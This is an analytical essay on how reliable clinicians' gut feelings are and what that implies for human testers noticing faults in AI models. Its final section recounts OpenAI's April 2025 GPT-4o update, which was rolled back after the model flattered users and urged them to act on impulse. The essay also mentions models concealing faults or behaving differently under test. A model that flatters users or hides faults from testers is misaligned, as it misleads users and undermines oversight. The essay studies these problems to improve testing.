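This validation shows that the questionnaire can detect a gut feeling, but not that the feeling is right, because the labels recorded what a doctor had felt, not what was wrong with the patient. Some items are more about plans than feelings. A doctor who knows exactly what is wrong could well agree, for example, with the item about the patient needing an earlier follow-up visit or a quicker referral than usual. The questionnaire may therefore pick up a good deal of ordinary worry that the doctor can explain.

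### Alarm about children who did not seem seriously ill

The most impressive result comes from *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, by Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues. In 2004, doctors in Flanders recorded two judgments about each acutely ill child before they had any test results. The first, called the clinical impression, was whether they thought the illness was serious, based on the history, observation and examination. The second was whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Of the 3,890 children, 21 went into hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia or meningitis.

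The most informative group is the 3,369 children whose illness did not seem serious on clinical assessment. Six of them had a serious infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the children, including two of those six. Acting on every gut feeling could therefore have caught two of the infections, but would also have raised 44 false alarms.

The likelihood ratio follows from these counts. The sensitivity was 2 out of 6, or 33%, and the false-alarm rate was 44 out of 3,363, or 1.3%. Dividing the first by the second gives 25.5. Before the alarm, the odds of a serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560:

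1/560 × 25.5 ≈ 1/22

Odds of 1 to 22 mean that one alarm in 23, or about 4%, was right. The share was low because serious infection was so rare in this group. The alarms were still useful. A doctor who rechecked only the children who prompted an alarm would find one serious infection for every 23 children rechecked, rather than one for about every 560, but would miss four of the six infections.

The figure of 25.5 is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends on two children. If the doctor had had no gut feeling about one of them, the ratio would have been about half as large. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 7.9 to 82. Between 1% and 2% of alarms would be right at the bottom of that range, and about 13% at the top.

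Doctors did not always refer a child when their gut feeling was correct. Nine of the 21 seriously ill children did not get a referral at the first visit, and the doctor had a gut feeling about four of those nine. One of the four was a drowsy five-year-old who didn't laugh and had a normal temperature. The doctor felt that something was wrong but settled on a working diagnosis of viral stomach and airway infections. The child had a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

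### Alarm in everyday consultations with adults

For *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings* (2022), Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues recruited 155 GPs in Spain. The GPs used the Gut Feelings Questionnaire with 1,487 adults who had all kinds of new complaints. They felt alarmed in 22% of consultations and reassured in 75%. The researchers then checked medical records for new diagnoses of cancer or another serious disease.

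After two months, 64 of the 1,385 patients they could assess had such a diagnosis, which is 4.6%. The sense of alarm had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 79%. With the unrounded figures, the likelihood ratio is 59.3 / 20.6, or about 2.9. The odds before the alarm were 64 to 1,321, or about 1 to 20.6:

1/20.6 × 2.9 ≈ 1/7

Odds of 1 to 7 are a probability of about 12%, so the Spanish alarms were right almost three times as often as the Belgian ones. Each Spanish alarm was far weaker evidence of serious disease, but serious disease was about 26 times as common among the Spanish patients. Likewise, AI testers whose concerns more often prove justified may simply be testing a worse model.

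The length of the follow-up has a similar effect. After six months, 18% of the patients who had alarmed their doctor in the Spanish study had received a serious diagnosis. But the likelihood ratio had fallen to 2.4, because many patients who had not alarmed their doctor had received one too.

The doctors felt reassured about roughly four in ten of the patients who turned out to have a serious disease within two months. The chance of such a disease was 4.6% overall and about 2.4% when the doctor felt reassured, which is still too high to rule it out. The figures for alarm may also be unrepresentative, since 43% of the invited GPs declined to take part, and those who took part may have become more suspicious because they knew they were being studied.

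Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues describe a French study by Barais and others that used the same questionnaire for patients with chest pain or breathlessness. Of these patients, 20% had a life-threatening disease, compared with 35% of those whose doctor felt alarm. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2.

### Coughs in England and fevers in Riga

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of children, and it gave the most discouraging result. It followed 8,394 children with a cough and respiratory infection who saw a GP or nurse in England. After examining each child, the clinician answered yes or no to the statement "my gut feeling is 'something is wrong'". Clinicians answered yes for 20% of the children.

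Within 30 days, 1.8% of the children who had caused alarm had gone into hospital with a respiratory infection, compared with 0.7% of the others. The counts give a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The researchers used an odds ratio of 2.47, meaning that the odds of admission were 2.47 times as high for children who had caused alarm as for the others. When they adjusted for other factors linked to admission, such as the child's age, wheezing, and skin drawing in around the ribs with each breath, the odds ratio fell to 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.89. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link. There was also no good evidence that alarm predicted which children would return to the practice in a worse state.

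However, the feeling strongly influenced treatment. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who alarmed them and 26% of the others. Turnbull and colleagues suspect that some clinicians rely too much on gut feeling in these cases.

Doctors' feelings of reassurance were more informative than their feelings of alarm at a hospital emergency department in Riga. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections*, Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019) studied 162 children with fever, 46 of whom (28%) had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling of serious illness about 42 children, and 23 of these (55%) had such an infection, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The researchers consider this too weak to be of much use, but the confidence interval, from 1.9 to 5.1, excludes 1, so the alarm was somewhat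 informative.

The doctors felt reassured about 46 children, of whom only two (4%) had a serious bacterial infection. Reassurance had a likelihood ratio of 8.8 as a sign that there was no such infection, with a very wide confidence interval (2.2 to 34.8). Not feeling alarmed was a much weaker sign, since 23 of the 120 children who raised no alarm (19%) had a serious infection. By analogy, testers who report no concerns about an AI model aren't necessarily confident in it, so an organisation that wants to know whether they are should ask them directly.

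The sample in Riga was small and unusual. Parents were more likely to take part if their child was waiting for test results, and the study included only four children from the lower-risk group whom doctors discharged quickly. With a more typical mix of patients, a smaller share of the alarms would probably have been right.

### Gut feelings about cancer

Early cancer often causes vague symptoms that usually have a harmless explanation, so a doctor's impression could be especially useful. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer in primary care*, combined four European studies. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.2 times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling as when they had not (confidence interval 2.3 to 7.9).

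Three of the four studies gave odds ratios between 4.9 and 6.4, and the fourth gave 1.9. The reviewers point out that the fourth used the term "gut feeling", whereas the others used terms such as "suspicion". A GP who suspects cancer may have noticed a specific symptom, which would make the suspicion more accurate than unexplained unease. The fourth study's ratio may also be lower because it covered patients whom Danish GPs had already referred to a special route for investigating possible cancer. Even those whose GP had no gut feeling had a 14% chance of cancer, so the comparison was between very worrying patients and fairly worrying ones.

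An odds ratio of about 4 is similar to that of a single well-known symptom. In lung cancer, for example, the review cites 4.3 for weight loss and 4.7 for breathlessness. The review leaves open whether a gut feeling is anything more than recognizing such warning signs.

In a 2023 review, *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*, Yao, Kaneko and colleagues estimated accuracy directly. Only six studies met the review's criteria, four of them had usable data, and none met every quality standard. The combined sensitivity was 40%, meaning that GPs had no gut feeling about six in ten of the patients who had cancer. Together with a specificity of 85%, this gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. British guidance recommends urgent investigation when the chance of cancer reaches 3%. The reviewers calculated that a gut feeling raises the chance to that level if more than 1.15% of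 patients with symptoms have cancer. They support the use of gut feelings in referral routes, some of which already accept them.

An earlier conference abstract, *Gut instinct for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*, reports that the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 3% to 35% across studies. Some of this variation may reflect differences in how common cancer was among the patients.

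Researchers have not studied doctors' gut feelings in every field of medicine. A 2024 review, *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain*, found that most individual signs and symptoms had little or no diagnostic value. The doctor's overall clinical diagnosis was the strongest indicator of serious illness, and the review suggests testing gut feelings in these patients too.

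### Why the results conflict

The main studies measured different things under the same name.

| Study | Patients | What counted as serious | How common it was | Likelihood ratio of alarm | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues | 3,369 children who did not seem seriously ill | Hospital stay with a serious infection | 0.2% | 25.5 | 4% |
| Turnbull and colleagues | 8,377 children with a cough | Hospital admission within 30 days | 0.9% | 1.9 (before adjustment) | 2% |
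| Urbane and colleagues | 162 children with fever in an emergency department | Serious bacterial infection | 28% | 3.1 | 55% |
| Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues | 1,385 adults with a new complaint | Cancer or other serious disease within two months | 4.6% | 2.9 | 12% |

An obvious difference is how readily the doctors reported alarm. The Belgian group reported it in about 1% of cases, and only when their own assessment was reassuring. Doctors in England and Spain reported it in a fifth or more of cases, and it could include any worry, explained or not. A rare alarm that contradicts the doctor's own assessment probably requires a stronger cue, so it should be more informative.

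But the definition can't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at children whose clinician reported a gut feeling but rated the illness as mild. These children made up 3% of the sample, and the odds ratio for admission was only 1.26 (confidence interval 0.38 to 4.13). The equivalent odds ratio from the Belgian counts is about 38. The English measure was only an approximation of the Belgian one, but the gap is too large to explain by chance in the English figures alone. The Belgian result may be unusually high because it depends on so few children, or the studies may differ in some other important way.

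Adjustment explains why the English study ultimately found no link. Suppose a doctor feels alarmed whenever a child wheezes, and never otherwise. If wheezing children are more likely to go into hospital, this doctor's alarms are informative. But once researchers compare wheezing children only with each other, and the other children only with each other, the alarm no longer helps predict who will be admitted. Something like this probably happened in England, where the odds of a gut feeling were nearly 15 times as high when a child had crackling sounds in the chest, and almost three times as high when a child wheezed. In Riga, doctors had noted at least one recognised warning sign in 21 of the 23 cases where their alarm was correct.

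An adjusted result therefore shows whether a doctor should consider the feeling in addition to a list of known signs. Such a list exists for coughs, and Turnbull and colleagues reasonably prefer the signs. Nobody has a list yet for an unknown failure mode in an AI system, so the accuracy of the unadjusted feeling is more relevant. Once a team knows which cues prompted a concern, it can test for them directly, and the feeling should add less.

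*Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score for evaluating chest pain in urgent primary care* reports that a checklist for patients with chest pain may become more accurate if it includes the doctor's sense of alarm. However, doctors' unaided judgment was more efficient than either version of the checklist. In *Integrating Clinical Signs at Presentation and Clinician's Non-analytical Reasoning in Prediction Models*, Urbane, Petrosina and colleagues (2022) considered doctors' alarm and reassurance alongside clinical signs when they built a model to predict serious infection in children with fever.

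The choice of outcome also determines which alarms count as right. The Belgian study counted specific serious infections, most of which had to be confirmed by a test such as an X-ray or a blood culture. The English study counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including bronchiolitis, croup and viral wheeze, which often cause breathing trouble that a doctor can see or hear. In Riga, an alarm about a child with viral meningitis would have counted as false, because the study looked only for bacterial infections. Similarly, if a tester senses that an AI model is manipulative and colleagues check only whether its statements are true, they may wrongly conclude that the model is fine.

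Finally, doctors are more likely to investigate or refer patients who alarm them. Spanish GPs ordered laboratory tests for 62% of the patients who alarmed them and 41% of the others. They sent 25% of the first group and 10% of the second to an emergency department. In a Norwegian study in the 2020 cancer review, GPs investigated 90% of patients when they had a gut feeling about cancer and 31% when they did not. Doctors who look harder find more disease, which can make their alarm seem more accurate than it was.

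Treatment could have the opposite effect. If antibiotics kept some of the English children out of hospital, correct alarms would be counted as false. Turnbull and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, because two other studies found that antibiotics did not reduce admissions for such infections.

Extra searching is the more serious problem for AI. If a tester worries about how a model treats anxious users, colleagues will read more of those conversations and will probably find more faults, even if the tester had no special insight. To learn whether the worry was informative, they would have to search equally hard in conversations that worried nobody.

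### Whether experience makes the feeling more accurate

Most GPs in the Dutch discussion groups believed that experience had made their gut feelings more reliable, but the measurements only partly support this belief.

In Belgium, the odds that a doctor would report a gut feeling separate from the clinical assessment fell by 5% with each year since medical school. When senior doctors did have such feelings, they were no more accurate than those of junior doctors. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors learn to use the relevant cues consciously, so cues that once caused a vague unease become part of their ordinary assessment. If so, the best AI testers may report fewer vague concerns than beginners because they can already say what is wrong.

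The English clinicians showed the opposite pattern. Those with less than ten years' experience reported a gut feeling about 10% of the children they saw, and those with 30 years or more about 22%. This may be because they were asked a broader question, which also let them report worries they could explain. Turnbull and colleagues conclude that "more experienced does not mean more accurate", apparently because gut feelings became more common with experience but did not predict admission after adjustment. A direct comparison of junior and senior clinicians' accuracy would be more convincing.

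In Riga, alarm had a likelihood ratio of 4.9 among certified paediatricians and 2.4 among doctors still in training, but the confidence intervals overlap. The specialists also raised an alarm less readily. They caught 39% of the infections with an 8% false-alarm rate, while the trainees caught 61% with a 26% rate. On d′, the measure from the mammogram experiments that separates accuracy from willingness to raise an alarm, the specialists scored about 1.1 and the trainees about 0.9. Most of the specialists' apparent advantage therefore comes from their greater caution about raising an alarm.

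The strongest figures in favour of experience come from a Dutch study by Donker and others, described in the 2020 cancer review. When GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients because of a gut feeling, 43% of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. But these figures don't show how many cancers either group missed, and gut feelings were also more often right for older patients. Experienced GPs may have been right more often because they had older patients or waited for stronger cues before referring anyone.

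Years of practice are a crude measure of what a doctor has had the chance to learn. Turnbull and colleagues argue that intuition depends on the quality of feedback as well as its quantity. A doctor who never finds out what happened to the patients they sent home could practise for decades without learning when they were wrong to feel reassured.

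## When intuition can be trusted, and whether AI testing qualifies

Years of practice do not reliably make doctors' gut feelings more accurate. Kahneman and Klein's general explanation is that intuition deserves trust only if the expert's environment contains cues that predict what will happen and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them. AI testing meets both conditions for some faults and neither for others, so the same tester may deserve a good deal of trust about a model's tone and very little about whether the model is hiding something.

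### Two rival traditions

The account is persuasive partly because its authors started from opposite views of experts. Klein comes from naturalistic decision making, which studies experienced people doing their jobs and grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters quickly spot the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider them. Simon and William Chase later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board. Klein's recognition-primed decision model applied the same idea to fire officers.

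Kahneman helped found the heuristics and biases tradition, which is more sceptical. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only some of the information that the clinicians had. Kahneman read Meehl's book the following year, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but his sense of insight persisted, and he called it the "illusion of validity".

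The traditions also hold experts to different standards. Klein's colleagues usually compare an expert with others in the same profession, while Kahneman's compare the expert with the best formula that uses the same information. An experienced clinician can easily outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula. Likewise, a tester who notices more than anyone else on the team may still miss most of a model's faults.

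Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about many things, but after several years of discussion they found their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman still enjoyed seeing overconfident experts fail, and Klein still disliked the word "bias". In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a similar consensus in the wider field that expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

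### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

A high-validity environment is a setting in which stable, learnable cues correlate with later outcomes. There are probably early signs that a burning building is about to collapse or that a baby has an infection. Stock prices are different because, if public information could predict that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Long-term political forecasting seems just as hard. Philip Tetlock studied experts' forecasts for many years and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, which they consider impossible, rather than to the forecasters.

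A cue can be valid without guaranteeing the outcome. Poker players lose many good bets, but skilled players still make better bets than beginners.

Experts can use cues without knowing what they are. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter studied neonatal nurses who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. The researchers asked them about specific cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Other nurses later learned the cues from a training programme. This is a useful precedent for AI testing, where a sign of trouble in one model may also mean nothing, or even be reassuring, in another.

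The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, which means long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The amount of practice needed varies greatly. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, but a child can learn to tell dogs from cats with far less.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". His best example is an early 20th-century doctor who often suspected that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he did not wash his hands between patients. Many of those patients did develop typhoid, because he had infected them. The doctor had plenty of experience and seemingly clear feedback, but he was causing the outcomes that confirmed his intuition.

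An AI tester who suspects that a model is deceiving people can fall into a similar trap by asking it accusing questions. A model that tends to agree with its users may well "confess", and the tester will feel vindicated. User ratings can also mislead testers. If users like flattery, a tester who learns from their ratings what a good reply looks like will gradually stop seeing flattery as a fault.

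### Expertise in one task may not carry over to another

In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed research on expertise in many occupations. He found that livestock judges, test pilots and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with hard figures such as money owed by customers but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm.

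Fractionated expertise is a problem because neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends. A financial analyst who often gets evidence of being right about a company's short-term prospects may carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Similarly, a programmer who is quick to notice careless code from a model may feel equally sure about the quality of its medical advice.

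The 2026 review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* describes a study in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German academic writing. They correctly identified 57% of the AI-written excerpts and 64% of the human-written ones, slightly better than chance. Lecturers read student writing as part of their job, but until recently they had no reason to learn to distinguish it from AI writing. The review also describes much smaller studies in which surgical peer reviewers and running coaches had similar trouble in their own fields.

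### Noticing an anomaly is not the same as judging one's own hunch

There is evidence that experts are good at sensing when something is wrong, yet people cannot tell their own skilled intuitions from poor rules of thumb. Kahneman and Klein reconcile these findings by distinguishing the ability to notice an anomaly from the ability to notice a faulty intuition. Experts notice an anomaly by comparing the situation with familiar ones and finding that it does not fit. To notice a faulty intuition, they would have to detect a similar mismatch in their own thinking, and even experts do not seem to be skilled at that.

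In AI testing, "I haven't seen this model answer like this before" deserves more weight than "I'm certain that something is wrong." The tester's certainty adds little, but a colleague can check whether the answer is unusual by looking at the model's earlier ones.

Some professionals seem to know their limits. Weather forecasters and structural engineers, for example, typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein link this restraint to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. AI testers can get clear feedback on some faults, but they have few standard methods, and the faults they miss mostly harm other people.

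Technical knowledge of AI does not seem to protect against overconfidence. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They overestimated their scores by four points on average, and those who knew more about AI tended to judge their performance less accurately. The participants were assessing themselves, not the AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about testers.

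### Recognising AI-written text

Researchers have studied whether people can recognise AI-written text much more than whether testers can sense that a model is faulty. The tasks differ, since an obviously machine-written text can have nothing wrong with it. But both require a reader to respond to subtle features of a model's writing, and researchers studying authorship know the right answer for every text.

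Most people are bad at telling AI-written text from human-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50–52% of the time, and another experiment in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants gave AI-written and human-written news almost identical ratings when judging who wrote it.

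The main evidence on the other side comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They had people read up to 300 English articles in sets of 60, half written by journalists and half by AI models from the same headlines. On the first set, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so their flags were almost worthless as evidence that an article was AI-written. Five people who regularly used AI for writing recognised 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

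These five were selected for their skill, so the results don't show that frequent users in general are this good. One had stood out in a pilot study. The researchers then recruited ten more frequent users with a background in writing or editing, and kept the four who passed a short test and then got at least 90% of the first set right. The first set exaggerates the group's skill because high scores on it were a condition of joining. On the other four sets, the five averaged about 86% correct on AI articles and 6% false alarms, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 14, still a very good result.

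The experts' comments suggest that they had learned valid cues, while non-experts relied on plausible but mistaken ones. Non-experts treated any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experts knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. Only one expert noticed that the models kept inventing people with the same few names, although 63% of the GPT‑4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Because the experts relied on different clues, a vote among them could correct many individual mistakes.

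The experts received no feedback during the study, but they had probably received it earlier at work. People who edit a chatbot's drafts know that the chatbot wrote them, so each draft is in effect a labelled example.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of feedback directly. In the experiment, 254 Czech speakers read pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT‑4o, and chose the one they thought was human. Half of the participants, selected at random, learned the right answer after every pair. They were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't learn the answers until the end. Only the group with immediate feedback improved during the experiment.

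Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, but participants without feedback did worse the more confident they were. When they chose the highest confidence level, they were right less than half the time. Some of them got most of the pairs wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken rule. One common rule seems to have been that the more readable text must be human, which is a clear case of attribute substitution. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were almost eight times as high when the participant found the human text more readable. With feedback they were 3.4 times as high, so 17 rounds of feedback had apparently made participants rely on readability less.

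Milička and colleagues found no link between accuracy and how often participants used AI. This does not necessarily contradict what Russell and colleagues found, because people can use a chatbot every day for recipes or homework without paying attention to how it writes. The passages in the Milička study were also only about 100 words long, and nobody had screened the participants for skill. Together, the two experiments suggest that regular use helps only if people pay attention to the relevant cues and have some way to find out whether their guesses were right.

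The skill can also fail when the model changes. One of the five experts who judged the English articles recognised between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three sets. When the researchers switched to the newer o1-pro, this expert recognised 17%, and then none once they instructed the model to sound more human. The expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The other four experts coped well with the new model. This expert's confidence would have been a poor warning of the failure, since even the non-experts, who performed near chance, rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on the first set, compared with 4.39 for the experts.

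### Predicting what a model will get wrong

People also need to judge where a model will succeed or fail. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is an early study of how people do this. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task.

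Some revisions were badly wrong. People who saw the model Llama 2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it then got wrong. The inference would be natural about a person, since people who can solve economics problems can usually add and multiply.

The researchers point out that such mistakes can make a better model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users know this. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. If users conclude that the second model is good at all mathematics, they will give it elementary calculus, and it will make more errors than the weaker model.

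Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models of the time. GPT‑4, the most capable, matched people's expectations best when users needed to be only 50% sure before relying on a model, and worst when they needed to be 99% sure. But the differences at 99% were tiny (scores ran from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the researchers estimated people's expectations using a statistical model of the survey answers. Each judgment also rested on a single answer from the AI model, so the results are weak evidence about a tester who has spent weeks with one.

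More experience may not be enough, though. In the experiments in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's success on mathematics tasks was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its success, and could keep making this mistake even after seeing many results. The Czech readers gave up their mistaken rule more easily. They could see at once that a particular choice was wrong, whereas someone who expects a model to solve the problems people find easy can dismiss each failure as a slip.

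A model's explanations can make matters worse by raising people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT‑4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanation of an earlier answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) similarly found that people generally overestimated the accuracy of models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

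Specialists may do better in their own fields. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were right more often on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, but the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Difficulty for humans was therefore a valid cue on these questions, although it was misleading on the ChatGPT mathematics tasks. Testers can't tell by intuition whether the cue is valid for a given kind of task, so they have to try each kind.

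### When a fixed rule does better than a person

Even if a tester has real skill, a simple rule may apply it better. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg took the diagnoses that 29 clinicians had made from the test profiles of 861 patients. For each clinician, he built a formula that copied the weight that person gave each test score. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because, unlike people, they applied the same weights every time. A later review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, found that formulas beat human judgment in 63, matched it in 65 and lost to it in only eight.

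Kahneman and Klein do not conclude that formulas should always replace people, because building a formula requires a trustworthy list of what to measure, a reliable way to tell which cases turned out badly, and a large set of similar cases. Conditions must also stay stable enough that the formula does not soon go out of date. Nobody knows what to measure for an unknown failure mode, so formulas usually replace testers' judgment later, once the cues testers rely on are known.

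In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to identify AI-written text, giving them a simple instruction and no examples. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones, matching the best specialised detector. Two models could also name the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Text from these companies' models must therefore contain very reliable cues, even though most human readers miss them.

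The result also weakens part of the case for human intuition, because the models could point to their own evidence without being given a list of features to look for. But the researchers did tell the models which question to answer, and much of the work of finding unknown failure modes is noticing that there is a question to ask.

### Which AI failures meet the conditions

Testing for visible faults of tone, style and reasoning comes closest to meeting both conditions. The cues are in the reply itself, and a tester can get feedback within minutes by repeating the prompt, comparing the answer with the previous model's or checking each step of an argument. This feedback is incomplete for tone, because a comparison can confirm that a new model praises people more than the old one did but cannot show whether the praise harms anyone.

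According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent language and the way a model cites sources can hide factual errors from human evaluators. Testers get clear feedback if they look everything up, but they may never discover the errors if they rely on how a reply sounds.

Other faults give testers very little to learn from. A rare fault may appear once in a tester's career. The effects of relying on a chatbot for months do not show up in any single conversation, and the people affected may not notice them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps them even with simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. If a model successfully conceals a fault, the tester gets no cue and may take the lack of one as evidence that the model is safe.

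Testers also have to keep relearning what is normal. Desai and colleagues tested 72 leading models that 13 developers had released in 28 months, or about one per developer every five months. A neonatal nurse's knowledge of sepsis stays useful for much longer than that. Hsu and Arnesen also found in 2026 that models may behave differently in tests than in comparable real work, so part of what testers learn may apply only to tests.

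The table applies the two conditions to eight kinds of failure. "Evidence" means that researchers have measured people's judgments on the same task or a closely related one, usually by testing ordinary readers or students rather than professional testers. "Inference" means that the entry follows from the conditions or from research in other fields.

| Kind of failure | Are there valid cues? | Is feedback quick and clear? | How far to trust a tester's feeling | Basis |
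|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing that sounds machine-made | Yes, and many are specific to one developer | Yes, if the tester learns who wrote each text | A lot, if the tester has a good record with similar models; otherwise very little | Evidence: Russell and colleagues; Milička and colleagues |
| A change of tone, such as more flattery | Yes, for people who know the previous version | Quick on whether the tone changed, slow on whether it does harm | A lot about the change, less about the harm | Inference |
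| Faulty reasoning shown in the reply | Yes, for people who know the subject | Yes, if someone can check the steps | A lot within the tester's own field | Inference |
| Factual errors in a fluent reply | Weak, because fluency hides them | Only if the tester looks up the facts | Little, especially if the feeling is that all is well | Evidence: *Plausibility as Failure*; *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* |
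| Failure on a kind of task nobody has tried yet | Mixed, because human difficulty is sometimes a good guide and sometimes not | Yes, once someone tries the task | Little, but somewhat more for specialists in the subject | Evidence: Vafa and colleagues; *Human Learning about AI*; *SciPredict* |
| Rare faults | Possibly clear when the fault appears | Too few examples to learn from | Enough to justify a closer look; a lack of concern means little | Inference, partly from studies of rare targets in visual search |
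| Slow effects on users, such as dependence | Few in a single conversation | No, it comes late and has many possible causes | Little in either direction | Inference |
| Faults that a model conceals or does not show in tests | Perhaps none | No, and a clean test may mislead | An alarm deserves a check, but a lack of concern is almost no evidence of safety | Inference |

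## How testers and researchers notice new failures

If Kahneman and Klein's conditions are right, AI testers should be quick to notice a change in a model's tone but less reliable at judging whether the change does harm. The best-documented case fits this fairly well. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, although some of the company's testers had said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

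### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers try out many small changes to the training process and then combine them in one model. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them on criteria such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and the process makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

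The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

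Most checks before launch looked good. Fixed tests, including tests of behaviour, gave generally favourable results, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

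The hands-on testers were less happy, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style.

Managers therefore had to weigh many good measurements against the unexplained unease of a few people. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says that such a review covers hundreds of signals. He argues that trusting measurements over gut checks is central to how AI researchers and engineers work, and that with so many measurements they can easily come to think nothing important is missing. OpenAI launched the model, mainly because the users who had tried it liked it, and has since described the decision as "the wrong call".

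The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the worst effects, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

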